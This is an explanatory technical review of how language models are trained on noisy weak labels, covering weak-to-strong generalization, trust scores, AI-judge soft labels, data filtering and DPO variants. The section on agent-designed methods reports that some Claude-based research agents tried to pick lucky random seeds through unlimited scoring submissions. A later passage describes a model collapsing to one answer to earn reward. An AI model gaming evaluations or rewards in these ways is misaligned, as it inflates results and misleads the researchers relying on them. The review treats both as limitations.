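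In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's expected error is at most the teacher's error, minus the average disagreement between the two, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero when the student's predictions equal the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. In that case, with squared error, a teacher error of 0.10 and a disagreement of 0.03 would leave the student with an error of 0.07. The student has averaged away the part of the error that varies from one teacher to another, but it still makes any mistake that all those teachers share.

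### A loss that trusts the student

The best-known attempt to limit copying is the auxiliary confidence loss from the 2023 experiments. It is a form of label refurbishment that mixes the teacher's label with the student's own rounded prediction:

target = (1 − α)·(teacher's probability of "yes") + α·(1 if the student's probability of "yes" is above t, otherwise 0)

In this loss, the coefficient α is global. It rises from 0 over the first 20% of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The threshold t is set for each batch so that exactly half the examples are above it. The student's prediction is rounded separately for each example.

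Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.8, and t is 0.6. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student can keep answering "yes". Ordinary training would pull the student towards the teacher's 0.3 and reverse its answer.

The batch threshold stops the student from drifting towards giving every example the same answer, but it also adds errors. In a random batch of 32 from a balanced dataset, the number of true "yes" answers differs from 16 by about two on average. Even a student that ranked every example perfectly would therefore have about 7% of its predictions rounded the wrong way. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) lowered α to 0.2 because the loss was unstable within small batches, and found only a slight benefit. The threshold also requires a task with few possible answers and a known balance between them.

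### Where the confidence loss helped

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the loss raised median recovery on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. On some datasets it helped little or hurt, for example when the teacher and student were close in size.

Later results on open models are mixed. EleutherAI's blog post *weak to strong* used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. That many wins would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good, but tests that also considered the size of the differences were not significant (p = 0.079 and 0.135). This is consistent with the original experiments, where the loss also made little difference at a similar scale.

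*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a clearer failure. With GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, the loss lowered accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the teacher's 64.9%, although it raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 82.2%. With a better teacher, it raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 80.9% to 82.5%. The loss probably reinforced the mistakes of a student that had not yet learned the task, a form of confirmation bias also seen in self-training.

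Lang and colleagues' own method decides for each question whether to trust the student or the teacher. A classifier trained on a different labelled dataset estimates the probability that the student will answer correctly. If that probability is above 0.8, the student's answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the method keeps the teacher's label but adjusts it slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With the better teacher, this method reached 83.9% on a commonsense reading task, compared with 81.4% for ordinary training and 81.3% for the confidence loss. Without the classifier, it scored 81.4%. Part of its lead may come from the additional true labels, which the other methods didn't have.

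### A loss that discounts uncertain labels

Reverse cross-entropy swaps the roles of teacher and student in the loss. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of q and the student gives it p, the loss is −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q). Its gradient with respect to p is −log(q/(1 − q)), so the strength of the pull depends on the teacher's confidence. A label of 0.95 pulls about seven times as hard as a label of 0.6. A label of 0.5 has no effect, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would pull the student towards 0.5. Reverse cross-entropy therefore in effect weights each label by the teacher's confidence, without a separate confidence score.

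The gains so far are modest but fairly consistent. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* reports that reverse cross-entropy consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy when GPT-2 models trained one another to recognize harmless responses. Lang and colleagues tested a closely related loss, which beat ordinary training by 0.4 to 2.1 points in all six combinations of teacher and task. Xu and colleagues recommend combining reverse and ordinary cross-entropy.

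### Scoring each label with a separate network

Another option is to discard the weak labels most likely to be wrong. The simplest rule keeps those with the highest teacher confidence. In early tests for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keeping the most confident 5% to 20% in each class helped only when the labels were very bad, around 60% accurate. The benefit disappeared at 70% to 80% accuracy, even though the teacher's confidence was typically well calibrated.

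Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a better source of information, the teacher's internal state:

1. The teacher answers questions from a labelled dataset, and the code marks each answer right or wrong.
2. A small network, the scorer, learns to predict those marks from the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer.
3. The teacher labels new questions, and the scorer estimates the probability that each label is correct.
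4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

Each label has its own score, but the number of labels kept is a global setting. For general-knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set that number to the count of correct teacher labels, up to 2,000. They needed the true answers to get this count, but not to choose which labels to keep.

The table compares ways of choosing labels, with the number of labels, the student and the training recipe held fixed. Figures are accuracy in percent. "True labels" means a budget-matched set of questions with correct answers. The untrained chess models scored zero because they rarely produced a valid move.

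| Task and student | No training | Random weak labels | Teacher's confidence | Trust scores | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition maths (AIME), Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Maths (MATH), Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
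| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Every selection rule here judges labels one at a time, so differences in their results come from the quality of the signal, not the level of weighting. For OLMo2-13B on general knowledge, selecting by the teacher's confidence beat random selection by 0.4 points, and selecting by trust scores beat it by 6.2 points. In all eight general-knowledge settings, confidence was within 0.4 points of random selection. Trust scores beat the teacher's confidence in 20 of the 21 combinations of task, teacher and student.

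A good signal for selecting weak labels helps less when randomly selected ones already work well. For Qwen3-14B on general knowledge, the results from randomly selected weak labels and true labels differed by only one point. On competition maths, trust scores gained between 0.6 and 2.4 points over random selection. For Qwen3-4B, a specialized reward model with 72 billion parameters did slightly better than trust scores, at 23.3%.

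Recovery figures from this paper are not comparable with the earlier ones, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure gains relative to the untrained student instead of the teacher. OLMo2-13B's teacher scored only 43.1% on general knowledge, so by the original formula the student would have a recovery of 81% before any training and 83% after training on random weak labels. By the newer formula, random weak labels recover 12% and trust scores recover 96%. The newer formula better shows what the labels contributed.

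### How far the scorer can be trusted

The general-knowledge results probably exaggerate how well a scorer works on new questions. AUC measures the scorer's accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. With the OLMo2 teacher, the AUC was between 0.996 and 1.000 on the ARC and OpenBookQA benchmarks, but 0.78 and 0.69 on the other two. The scorer had trained on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. MMLU has only about 16,000 questions of its own, and its auxiliary training set of about 100,000 comes from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the scorer used that set, its training data included the answers to many of the questions it later scored.

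Such an overlap would make accurate scores look easier to get than they are, but it would not undermine the comparison between signals, since the student still gained much more from accurately chosen labels than from labels the teacher was confident about. The Llama result on MATH is more reassuring, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues report training that scorer on GSM8K, a separate set of school maths problems. On MATH, randomly chosen weak labels made the student worse, labels chosen by the teacher's confidence made it worse still, and labels chosen by trust scores recovered most of the gain from true labels.

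The scorer doesn't transfer to a different kind of task. When trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions, it had an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.92 for the scorer trained on MMLU. Its scores were still well calibrated, with an average error of only about 3 percentage points, but they were nearly useless for choosing labels. The scorer also needs a fair amount of labelled data. On chess, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

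The true labels matter more than access to hidden states. EleutherAI also used internal activations to filter labels, but it took the activations from the student and trained the filters on the weak teacher's labels, so the filters could learn the teacher's mistakes. Dropping the 10% of labels that disagreed most with these filters gave worse results than keeping every label.

Selection also changes which questions the student sees. With the smallest maths teacher, the two hardest levels made up 67% of the available problems but only 12% of those selected. In chess, Qwen3-14B did better with trust scores than with true labels, and most of that advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the true labels, accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 39.9% for true labels on other puzzles. Easier puzzles don't fully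 explain this difference, because random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

### Methods found by AI agents

The largest recoveries on a hard preference task come from methods that AI agents designed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to train a 4-billion-parameter student on a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher's judgements of chatbot responses. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on the teacher's most confident labels, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days.

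Several of their methods assess each label separately. One, with a recovery of 93%, looks for a direction in the student's activations that separates true from false statements, and sharply reduces the weight of any weak label that conflicts with it. Another, with a recovery of 78%, estimates the teacher's error rates for each example and combines them with the student's probability using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A a 40% chance of being better, and the teacher picks A 80% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when it isn't. If the teacher picks A, the label's probability for A rises from 40% to 64%. It would stay at 40% if the teacher were equally likely to pick A whether or not A was better.

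A simpler method recovered 68% using only the teacher's confidence. It trains first on the half of the labels the teacher is most confident in, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This suggests that a weak signal may be more useful for ordering labels than for discarding them, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordering labels instead of discarding them.

These figures may be optimistic. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried to use this to pick lucky random seeds. When Wen and colleagues applied the method based on Bayes' rule to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training code, the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The student's own preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels.

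### One weight for each teacher

With a single teacher, a weight on the teacher is global, applying equally to every label, so by itself it changes almost nothing. With several teachers, the weights determine which label is used when the teachers disagree. Suppose one teacher is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right 79% of the time. Weighting each teacher by its log-odds of being right, log(p/(1 − p)), lets the best teacher outvote the other two combined, which raises accuracy to 90%.

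Jeon and colleagues (2025) developed RAVEN, which learns a weight for each teacher while training the student. They designed it for cases where the new data differ from what the teachers trained on, and found that more accurate teachers received higher weights. Learning a few teacher weights is easier than learning one for every label, but a teacher that is reliable on one topic and poor on another gets the same weight on both. The method could also miss a mistake that several teachers share, because their labels would agree.

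Agreement between teachers can instead indicate how much to trust each label. In the tests by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, keeping only labels on which two teachers agreed raised OLMo2-13B's general-knowledge accuracy from 74.7% to 76.7%, but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 86.0% to 85.1%. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) also uses several teachers, and combines them with a version of the confidence loss that gradually gives more weight to the student's own predictions during training.

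### Errors that relabelling leaves behind

The strong model could rewrite flawed weak labels before training on them. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, in their statistical model, neither this kind of refinement nor direct training on weak labels converges to the right answers, however many labels there are.

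One analysis assumes that a strong model can respond in several ways, such as in different personas, and that the developer wants only one of them. The weak teacher demonstrates the right persona but answers less well than the strong model could. Training the strong model directly on the teacher's answers teaches it to answer poorly too. In refinement, the strong model instead reads some of the teacher's examples, infers which persona they show, and writes new answers to train on. If it still gives the wrong persona a 10% probability after reading the examples, about 10% of the new labels will be in the wrong persona. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't change that share.

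Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized alternative that does converge under their assumptions. It sorts the strong model's own responses by persona, uses the weak labels only to identify the right group, and trains on that group. In a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, direct training reduced accuracy, and refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The alternative preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. The researchers caution that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the different ways of responding are harder to separate.

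The proof doesn't cover weighting or filtering, but those methods can't remove an error that all the labels share either.

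## Does it help to soften or filter an AI judge's verdicts?

Soft labels from an AI judge can help if they measure how likely each verdict is to be correct; otherwise, hard labels can work better. Filtering out uncertain verdicts removes many errors, but it also removes the most difficult comparisons. A developer can instead save those comparisons for the end of training or send them to a stronger judge. Few experiments compare a filtered set with a random set of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much the filtering itself helps.

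### From a verdict to a training target

As the first section described, Lee and colleagues averaged a judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses and trained a reward model on the resulting soft labels. The judge could first write out its reasoning, which was added to the prompt before it gave a verdict. They then trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning to earn high rewards. They also tested a version without a reward model, in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during training and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability of each score. With a small judge, people preferred summaries from this version 60% of the time. DPO, the third method, needs a preferred and a rejected response, so it uses hard labels unless the developer changes the loss, as in the methods in the next section.

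Averaging a judge's probabilities over both response orders can make position bias look like uncertainty about which response is better. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the soft label is 0.6. A judge that gives A 0.6 in both positions produces the same label, even though its verdict doesn't depend on the order.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists two other ways to get a soft score: asking the judge many times and averaging the verdicts, or asking it for a number. Repetition adds little if the answers rarely change. In a similar case, *Switchcraft* (2026) trains a small model to choose the best language model for each query. Its developers ran every candidate model 20 times per query and used the share of correct answers as a soft label. Most shares were close to 0 or 1, so the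 soft labels were nearly identical to hard ones.

Some judges' verdicts contain little information to soften. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), verdicts from a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the existing labels 49.6% to 50.2% of the time on three preference datasets, which is no better than a coin toss.

### Soft labels as built-in weights

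A soft label also acts as a weight. Let p be the reward model's probability that A is better, and q the soft label. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the gap between the two scores is p − q. An untrained reward model has p near 0.5, so the initial pull towards A is about q − 0.5, which is half the label's reliability. If the judge is calibrated, training on soft labels therefore starts with the best weights from the averaging example, where an easy label counts three times as much as a hard one.

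The table applies this to the running example. The last column gives the score gap at which a label stops pulling.

| Label | Initial pull, easy question | Initial pull, hard question | Gap where the pull ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.50 | Never |
| Soft (0.95 or 0.65) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2.94 or 0.62 |
| Soft, limited to 40–60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) gives some evidence that soft labels carry this extra information. Among news texts that a language model gave the same hard label, a larger share of human annotators often agreed with the label when the model gave it a higher probability. But when researchers used the labels in a regression, soft labels consistently beat hard ones only after a correction based on human labels.

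### The 40–60% limit in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot using an AI judge that compared responses according to written principles. When the judge answered directly, soft labels, which keep the judge's probabilities, worked much better than hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. When the judge reasoned first, it usually settled on one response before giving its verdict, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

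One remedy was to clamp the judge's probabilities, raising anything below 40% to 40% and lowering anything above 60% to 60%. Without the clamp, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly, and clamping to 40–60% helped more.

The clamp is a global limit on per-example confidence. If almost every probability is near 0 or 1, it gives nearly every verdict the same confidence of 60%. Training then stops pushing the scores apart when the gap reaches 0.41, whereas multiplying the loss by a constant would leave hard labels pushing them apart indefinitely. Smaller gaps between rewards also make the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot matter more, unless the developer rescales the rewards.

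The harm from clamping depends on how good the original confidence was. In the running example, the clamp turns both 0.95 and 0.65 into 0.60, which erases the useful difference between easy and hard questions. If the judge's confidence had been 0.99 on every question, there would have been no difference to erase.

### When hard labels work better

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which soft labels did worse than hard ones. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models to score each step of a mathematical solution. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution from that point eight times. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the right final answer. The hard label was "correct" if at least one did.

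In an early experiment, hard and soft labels performed about equally. The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose the best of eight solutions. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the chosen solution was right 65.5% of the time with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, both models had an average F1 score of 40.2.

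Zhang and colleagues then built a set of 3 million examples and used a second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge every step. They kept a solution only if the judge and the completions agreed on where the first error was, which left 1.5 million examples. Hard and soft labels again performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better on both tests afterwards.

The researchers suggest that noise hid the difference before filtering, and they give two reasons why soft labels did worse afterward. First, a step is either right or wrong, so labeling a correct step below 1 makes right and wrong steps harder to tell apart. Second, eight completions give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points.

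A calculation suggests why filtering helped hard labels more than soft ones. Suppose a step in a difficult problem is correct, but the model completes the solution successfully only 30% of the time. The step will get a hard label of "correct" 94% of the time, and its soft label will average 0.3. If a step is wrong but the model still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, the step will get a hard label of "correct" 57% of the time, and its soft label will average 0.1. The judge can remove many of these wrong hard labels, but filtering can't raise a correct step's soft label from 0.3 to 1.

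These soft labels measure how easily a model can finish the problem, not the probability that a step is correct. The result is therefore weak evidence against soft labels from a calibrated judge. The initial setup also used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones, so the choice of loss may have contributed to the difference.

Filtering improved results for both kinds of label despite halving the data, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. But the filter also added information from a second model. In a separate test with 860,000 solutions, labels from the completions gave an F1 score of 40.1 on ProcessBench, and the judge's labels gave 46.5. Keeping only the 40% of solutions on which both sources agreed gave about the same result as using the judge's labels on the full set. For a developer who already has the judge's labels, this filter may therefore make training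 more efficient but improve accuracy little.

### Filtering a model's own preference pairs

*Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes uncertainty-enhanced preference optimization (UPO), which applies a filter when a chatbot trains on its own responses. The chatbot writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the code forms preference pairs. A second model, the estimator, then judges each pair ten times with different parts of its network switched off at random.

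The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the ten predictions, so it is high when the ten runs disagree. If all ten give a probability of 0.6, the score is 0. If five give 0.95 and five give 0.25, the average is still 0.6 but the score is 0.29. Pairs with lower scores are more likely to be used for training.

This score isn't the probability of an error. A steady 0.6 counts as reliable, although a calibrated estimator would be wrong about such pairs 40% of the time. As printed, the formula also gives a low score to a pair that the estimator consistently classifies as mislabelled.

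| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs only | 9.1% | 88.5% | 55.8% |
| With all generated pairs | 10.8% | 87.1% | 54.7% |
| With pairs chosen by uncertainty | 13.0% | 88.9% | 56.3% |

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a chatbot's responses with GPT-4's, while GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems. The middle row uses every generated pair, so the advantage of selection can't come from having more data. On mathematics, training on all the pairs was worse than stopping after the original ones. However, without a random subset of the same size for comparison, we can't tell whether part of the gain came from training on fewer generated pairs.

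The estimator may also be more elaborate than necessary. In a check of 200 pairs from each of three datasets, choosing by uncertainty reduced the noise rate by more than 20% compared with random selection, but by only a little over 3% compared with choosing the pair with the largest reward gap. The second difference is too small to detect reliably with 200 pairs.

UPO also softens the labels that pass its filter by mixing in some loss on the reversed preference. Removing the softening lowered the AlpacaEval win rate from 13.0% to 12.7%, a much smaller effect than removing the filter. The printed formula for this step is probably a misprint, because it gives the reversed preference at least half the weight, which would cancel or reverse the label.

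### Saving the difficult pairs for later

Filtering by confidence mostly discards pairs in which the two responses are close in quality. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used LLaMA-3.3-70B to judge pairs of summaries that people had already compared. It was less accurate on pairs where the human annotators were less confident. But a reward model also needs training on close pairs, because it will have to score similar responses during reinforcement learning.

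Lin and colleagues control how difficult each pair is by changing how they produce it. For easy pairs, they prompt a model for one good response and one bad one. For intermediate pairs, they match one of those prompted responses, good or bad, with an ordinary response. Hard pairs contain two ordinary responses, and only these pairs need an AI judge. The reward model trains on the easy pairs first and the hard ones last.

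The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's, averaged across harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization. Every method used the same number of pairs.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Gemma-1-2B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 82% | 85% |
| Hard pairs only, in random order | 83% | 88% |
| Mixed, hard to easy | 79% | 81% |
| Mixed, stages in random order | 84% | 86% |
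| Mixed, easy to hard by type of pair | 91% | 93% |
| Mixed, easy to hard by a score for each pair | 91% | 93% |

Training on easy pairs alone was no better than training on hard pairs alone, even though the easy pairs should have had fewer wrong labels. The mixture helped only when the easy pairs came first, so the order mattered more than the choice of pairs, possibly because training then ends on ordinary responses, the kind the reward model will later have to score.

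The last two rows compare a group setting with a per-example one. Scoring each pair with the reward model during training gave no overall advantage over sorting the pairs into a few types, and took more computation. A developer who controls how the pairs are made may therefore not need a confidence value for each one.

This experiment controls for the number of pairs, but it doesn't directly test filtering, because the easy pairs contain different responses, whereas a filter would select from one fixed set. CW-PO, covered in the next section, offers a closer comparison of weighting with filtering.

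### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Another option is to relabel the uncertain pairs. In the running example, suppose a stronger judge is right about 90% of the hard questions and no better than the teacher on easy ones. The variance formula from the averaging example gives the value of each choice, with the best weights in every case:

| What happens to the 1,000 labels | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
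|---|---|
| Drop the 500 hard ones | 405 |
| Keep them all | 450 |
| Relabel 500 at random | 588 |
| Relabel the 500 hard ones | 725 |

Relabelling also keeps the hard questions in the training data, so the data doesn't shift towards easy inputs. But it requires 500 calls to the stronger judge.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested this approach during reinforcement learning. A reward model with 8 billion parameters compared most pairs of responses, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judged the pairs on which the reward model was uncertain. The uncertainty score measured how far a pair was from the reward model's training data. The researchers chose this score because a stronger judge may help with unfamiliar inputs but can't settle comparisons on which people disagree.

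On RM-Bench, a difficult test of reward models, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 alone 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of random pairs. Uncertain pairs took the judge longer, but choosing them still helped when the total time was equal. On another benchmark, RewardBench, sending uncertain pairs to the judge gave 90.6% accuracy in 540 seconds, while sending random pairs gave 89.1% in 541.

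The gains were smaller for the chatbots trained with these rewards. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge. It rose to 29.8% when about 18% of the pairs, chosen by uncertainty, went to the judge, and to 28.5% when a similar share was chosen at random. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, choosing at random did slightly better than choosing by uncertainty at the lowest number of judge calls.

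The random comparison separates the effect of the choice of pairs from the effect of the number of calls. But Xu and colleagues didn't test a version that drops the uncertain pairs, so their results don't show how relabelling compares with filtering.

### Weighting by the reliability of the answers

A comparison may also teach a model little if both answers are poor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*Conformal Feedback Alignment*, 2026) therefore base each comparison's weight on how reliable its answers are, instead of on the verdict. They sample several answers to the same prompt and treat an answer as more reliable if it appears often or resembles the most frequent one.

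The method uses conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off on each answer's score so that the answers passing it include a correct one with a chosen probability. Chen and colleagues use two cut-offs, for probabilities of 50% and 80%, and set them with 100 examples from each dataset. Each pair gets one of three weights, depending on whether both answers are in the 50% set, both are in the 80% set, or one is in each. The code scores each answer separately, but the final weighting is closer to a group weight.

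The statistical guarantee covers only the chance that a set contains a correct answer, not the chance that a particular answer is correct or that the judge chose the better one.

Chen and colleagues compared their weighting method with unweighted training on three models and three datasets, using both DPO and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored the results out of 100, and the weighted version scored higher in all 18 comparisons, by 0.31 to 1.62 points. But in a test on summarization, weighting by the confidence the judge stated when asked gave worse results than unweighted DPO.

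Weighting keeps every pair, so it need not change the amount of data. But the method also generates new answers for each dataset, so the comparison with unweighted models isolates the effect of the weights only if those models trained on the same answers.

### Using a model's own votes as rewards

A model can also act as its own judge by answering the same question several times and comparing the results. A hard majority reward gives each solution 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. A soft reward gives each solution the share of solutions that reached the same answer. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards in *Don't Peek at the Answer*.

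Suppose eight solutions give the answer 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. The hard rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the soft rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. The hard rewards become +1, −1 and −1, and the soft ones become about +0.8, −0.3 and −2.3. The soft reward therefore discourages the runner-up much less than the hard reward does, and the rare answer more.

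If only two answers appear and one has more votes, this rescaling makes the soft and hard rewards identical. With a 5–3 split, for example, soft rewards of 0.625 and 0.375 give the same training signal as hard rewards of 1 and 0. Softening therefore matters mainly when there are at least three different answers, or a tie.

Ye and colleagues trained three models on the same 7,500 mathematics problems, so the comparison isn't affected by the amount of data:

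| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority voting | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Full method, with soft rewards | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Full method, with hard rewards | 34.6% | 31.0% | 42.8% |
| Full method, without masking | 34.2% | 30.7% | 42.2% |
| Rewards from true answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

Averaged over nine benchmarks, soft rewards added 0.2 to 0.6 points and masking added 0.5 to 1.1. Masking stops the reward from directly changing the words of the final answer, and it also prevented training from collapsing. Without it, the model could earn high rewards by giving the same answer to every question, a form of exploitation that a later section covers.

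The strength of the mask is a global setting. Training stayed stable when the answer words received a quarter of the normal reward signal, worsened gradually at half, and collapsed quickly at three-quarters. This setting therefore mattered more than whether each answer's reward was hard or soft.

Collecting more votes didn't solve the problem either. Without the full method's extra comparisons between solutions, using 64 solutions instead of 8 for Qwen3-1.7B took about five times as long but left its average score unchanged at 34.4%.

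## In preference training, which works best: one setting, a batch setting or a pair setting?

The experimental results conflict. In the most direct comparison, a batch setting did best and a pair setting did worst, but three later studies report that weighting each pair separately beats coarser methods. All three keep their weights within limits, while the pair setting that did worst had no limits. This difference probably explains part of the conflict, but no experiment tests it directly.

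### One flip rate for every pair

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, is the global option. It applies backward correction to preference pairs. If ε is the assumed chance that a label names the wrong response, the loss on a pair is

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(given label) − ε·ℓ(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

where ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss. The formula assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong.

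Let z be the model's log-odds that the labelled response is better. The gradient of ordinary DPO pushes z upwards with strength σ(−z), which is close to 1 when the model contradicts the label and close to 0 when it already agrees. Robust DPO changes this strength to σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), adding the same constant for every pair. The table compares a pair that the model ranks against its label (σ(−z) = 0.95) with one that it already fits (0.05).

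| Assumed flip rate | Coefficients on the two losses | Pull, contradicted pair | Pull, fitted pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 and −0.13 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 1.28 | 0.38 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 3 and −2 | 2.95 | 2.05 | 1.4 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 and −24.5 | 25.45 | 24.55 | 1.04 |

A higher flip rate makes the pairs' influence on training more equal, which reduces the extra influence of wrong labels that contradict the model's predictions. As the rate approaches one half, all pairs have almost the same influence, and the loss becomes a small difference between two very large numbers, so chance errors dominate it. At exactly one half, the formula divides by zero.

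Flip rates near one half do occur. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, compared ways of training small language models to label preference pairs. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, one kind of annotator agreed with the human labels about 52% of the time and another about 64%. If the human labels were all correct, the flip rates would be 48% and 36%, and robust DPO would need coefficients of 13 and −12 for the first annotator. The researchers set ε to 0.1 in all their robust DPO experiments.

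### One β for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, adapt DPO's strength parameter β instead. In their initial experiment with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on ordinary HH-RLHF pairs. A higher β tended to help on pairs with a much larger difference in quality. They concluded that β should be low for pairs close in quality and high for pairs far apart.

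Their method measures how easy a pair is by its reward gap Mᵢ, which is a base value β₀ times the term in square brackets in the DPO loss. A positive gap means that training has already moved the model towards the preferred response. The pair and batch versions are

pair: βᵢ = β₀·[1 + α(Mᵢ − M₀)]

batch: β = β₀·[1 + α(M̄ − M₀)]

where M̄ is the average gap in the batch, α sets how strongly β responds, and M₀ is a running average of M̄. After each batch, M₀ becomes 0.9·M₀ + 0.1·M̄. The base value β₀ is 0.1 and a batch has 64 pairs.

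To compare the levels, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures of ordinary HH-RLHF pairs and easy ones, in which a response from a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B replaced the original rejected response. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred response.

| Setting for β | 10% easy pairs | 40% easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
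| One fixed value | 50.17 | 29.15 |
| One value for each pair | 49.18 | 16.82 |
| One value for each batch | 57.68 | 34.92 |

With 20% and 30% easy pairs, the batch setting beat the fixed setting by 5.6 and 3.3 points. The pair setting was one point below the fixed setting at the first mixture and 12 points below it at the last. Wu and colleagues attribute the pair setting's weaker results to outliers, pairs with unusually large or negative reward gaps. Reward gaps were more widely spread after training with pair settings than with batch settings.

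The labels in this test came from people, and the signal came from the model being trained. The full method also includes a filter that keeps 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with gaps near M₀, so the "batch" method is partly per-pair. In a separate test on ordinary HH-RLHF pairs, the win rate was 51.5% with a fixed β, 53.4% with the filter alone, 55.2% with the batch β alone and 57.1% with both. For two smaller models, the batch β alone raised the win rate by a point or less.

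It is surprising that the batch β makes much difference. Averaging over 64 pairs shrinks the random variation in the gap by a factor of eight. If individual gaps had a standard deviation of 1 and α were 0.6, β would typically differ from its base value by 60% when set for each pair, but by only about 8% when set for each batch. M₀ also follows the average gap, so β has no lasting tendency to rise or fall.

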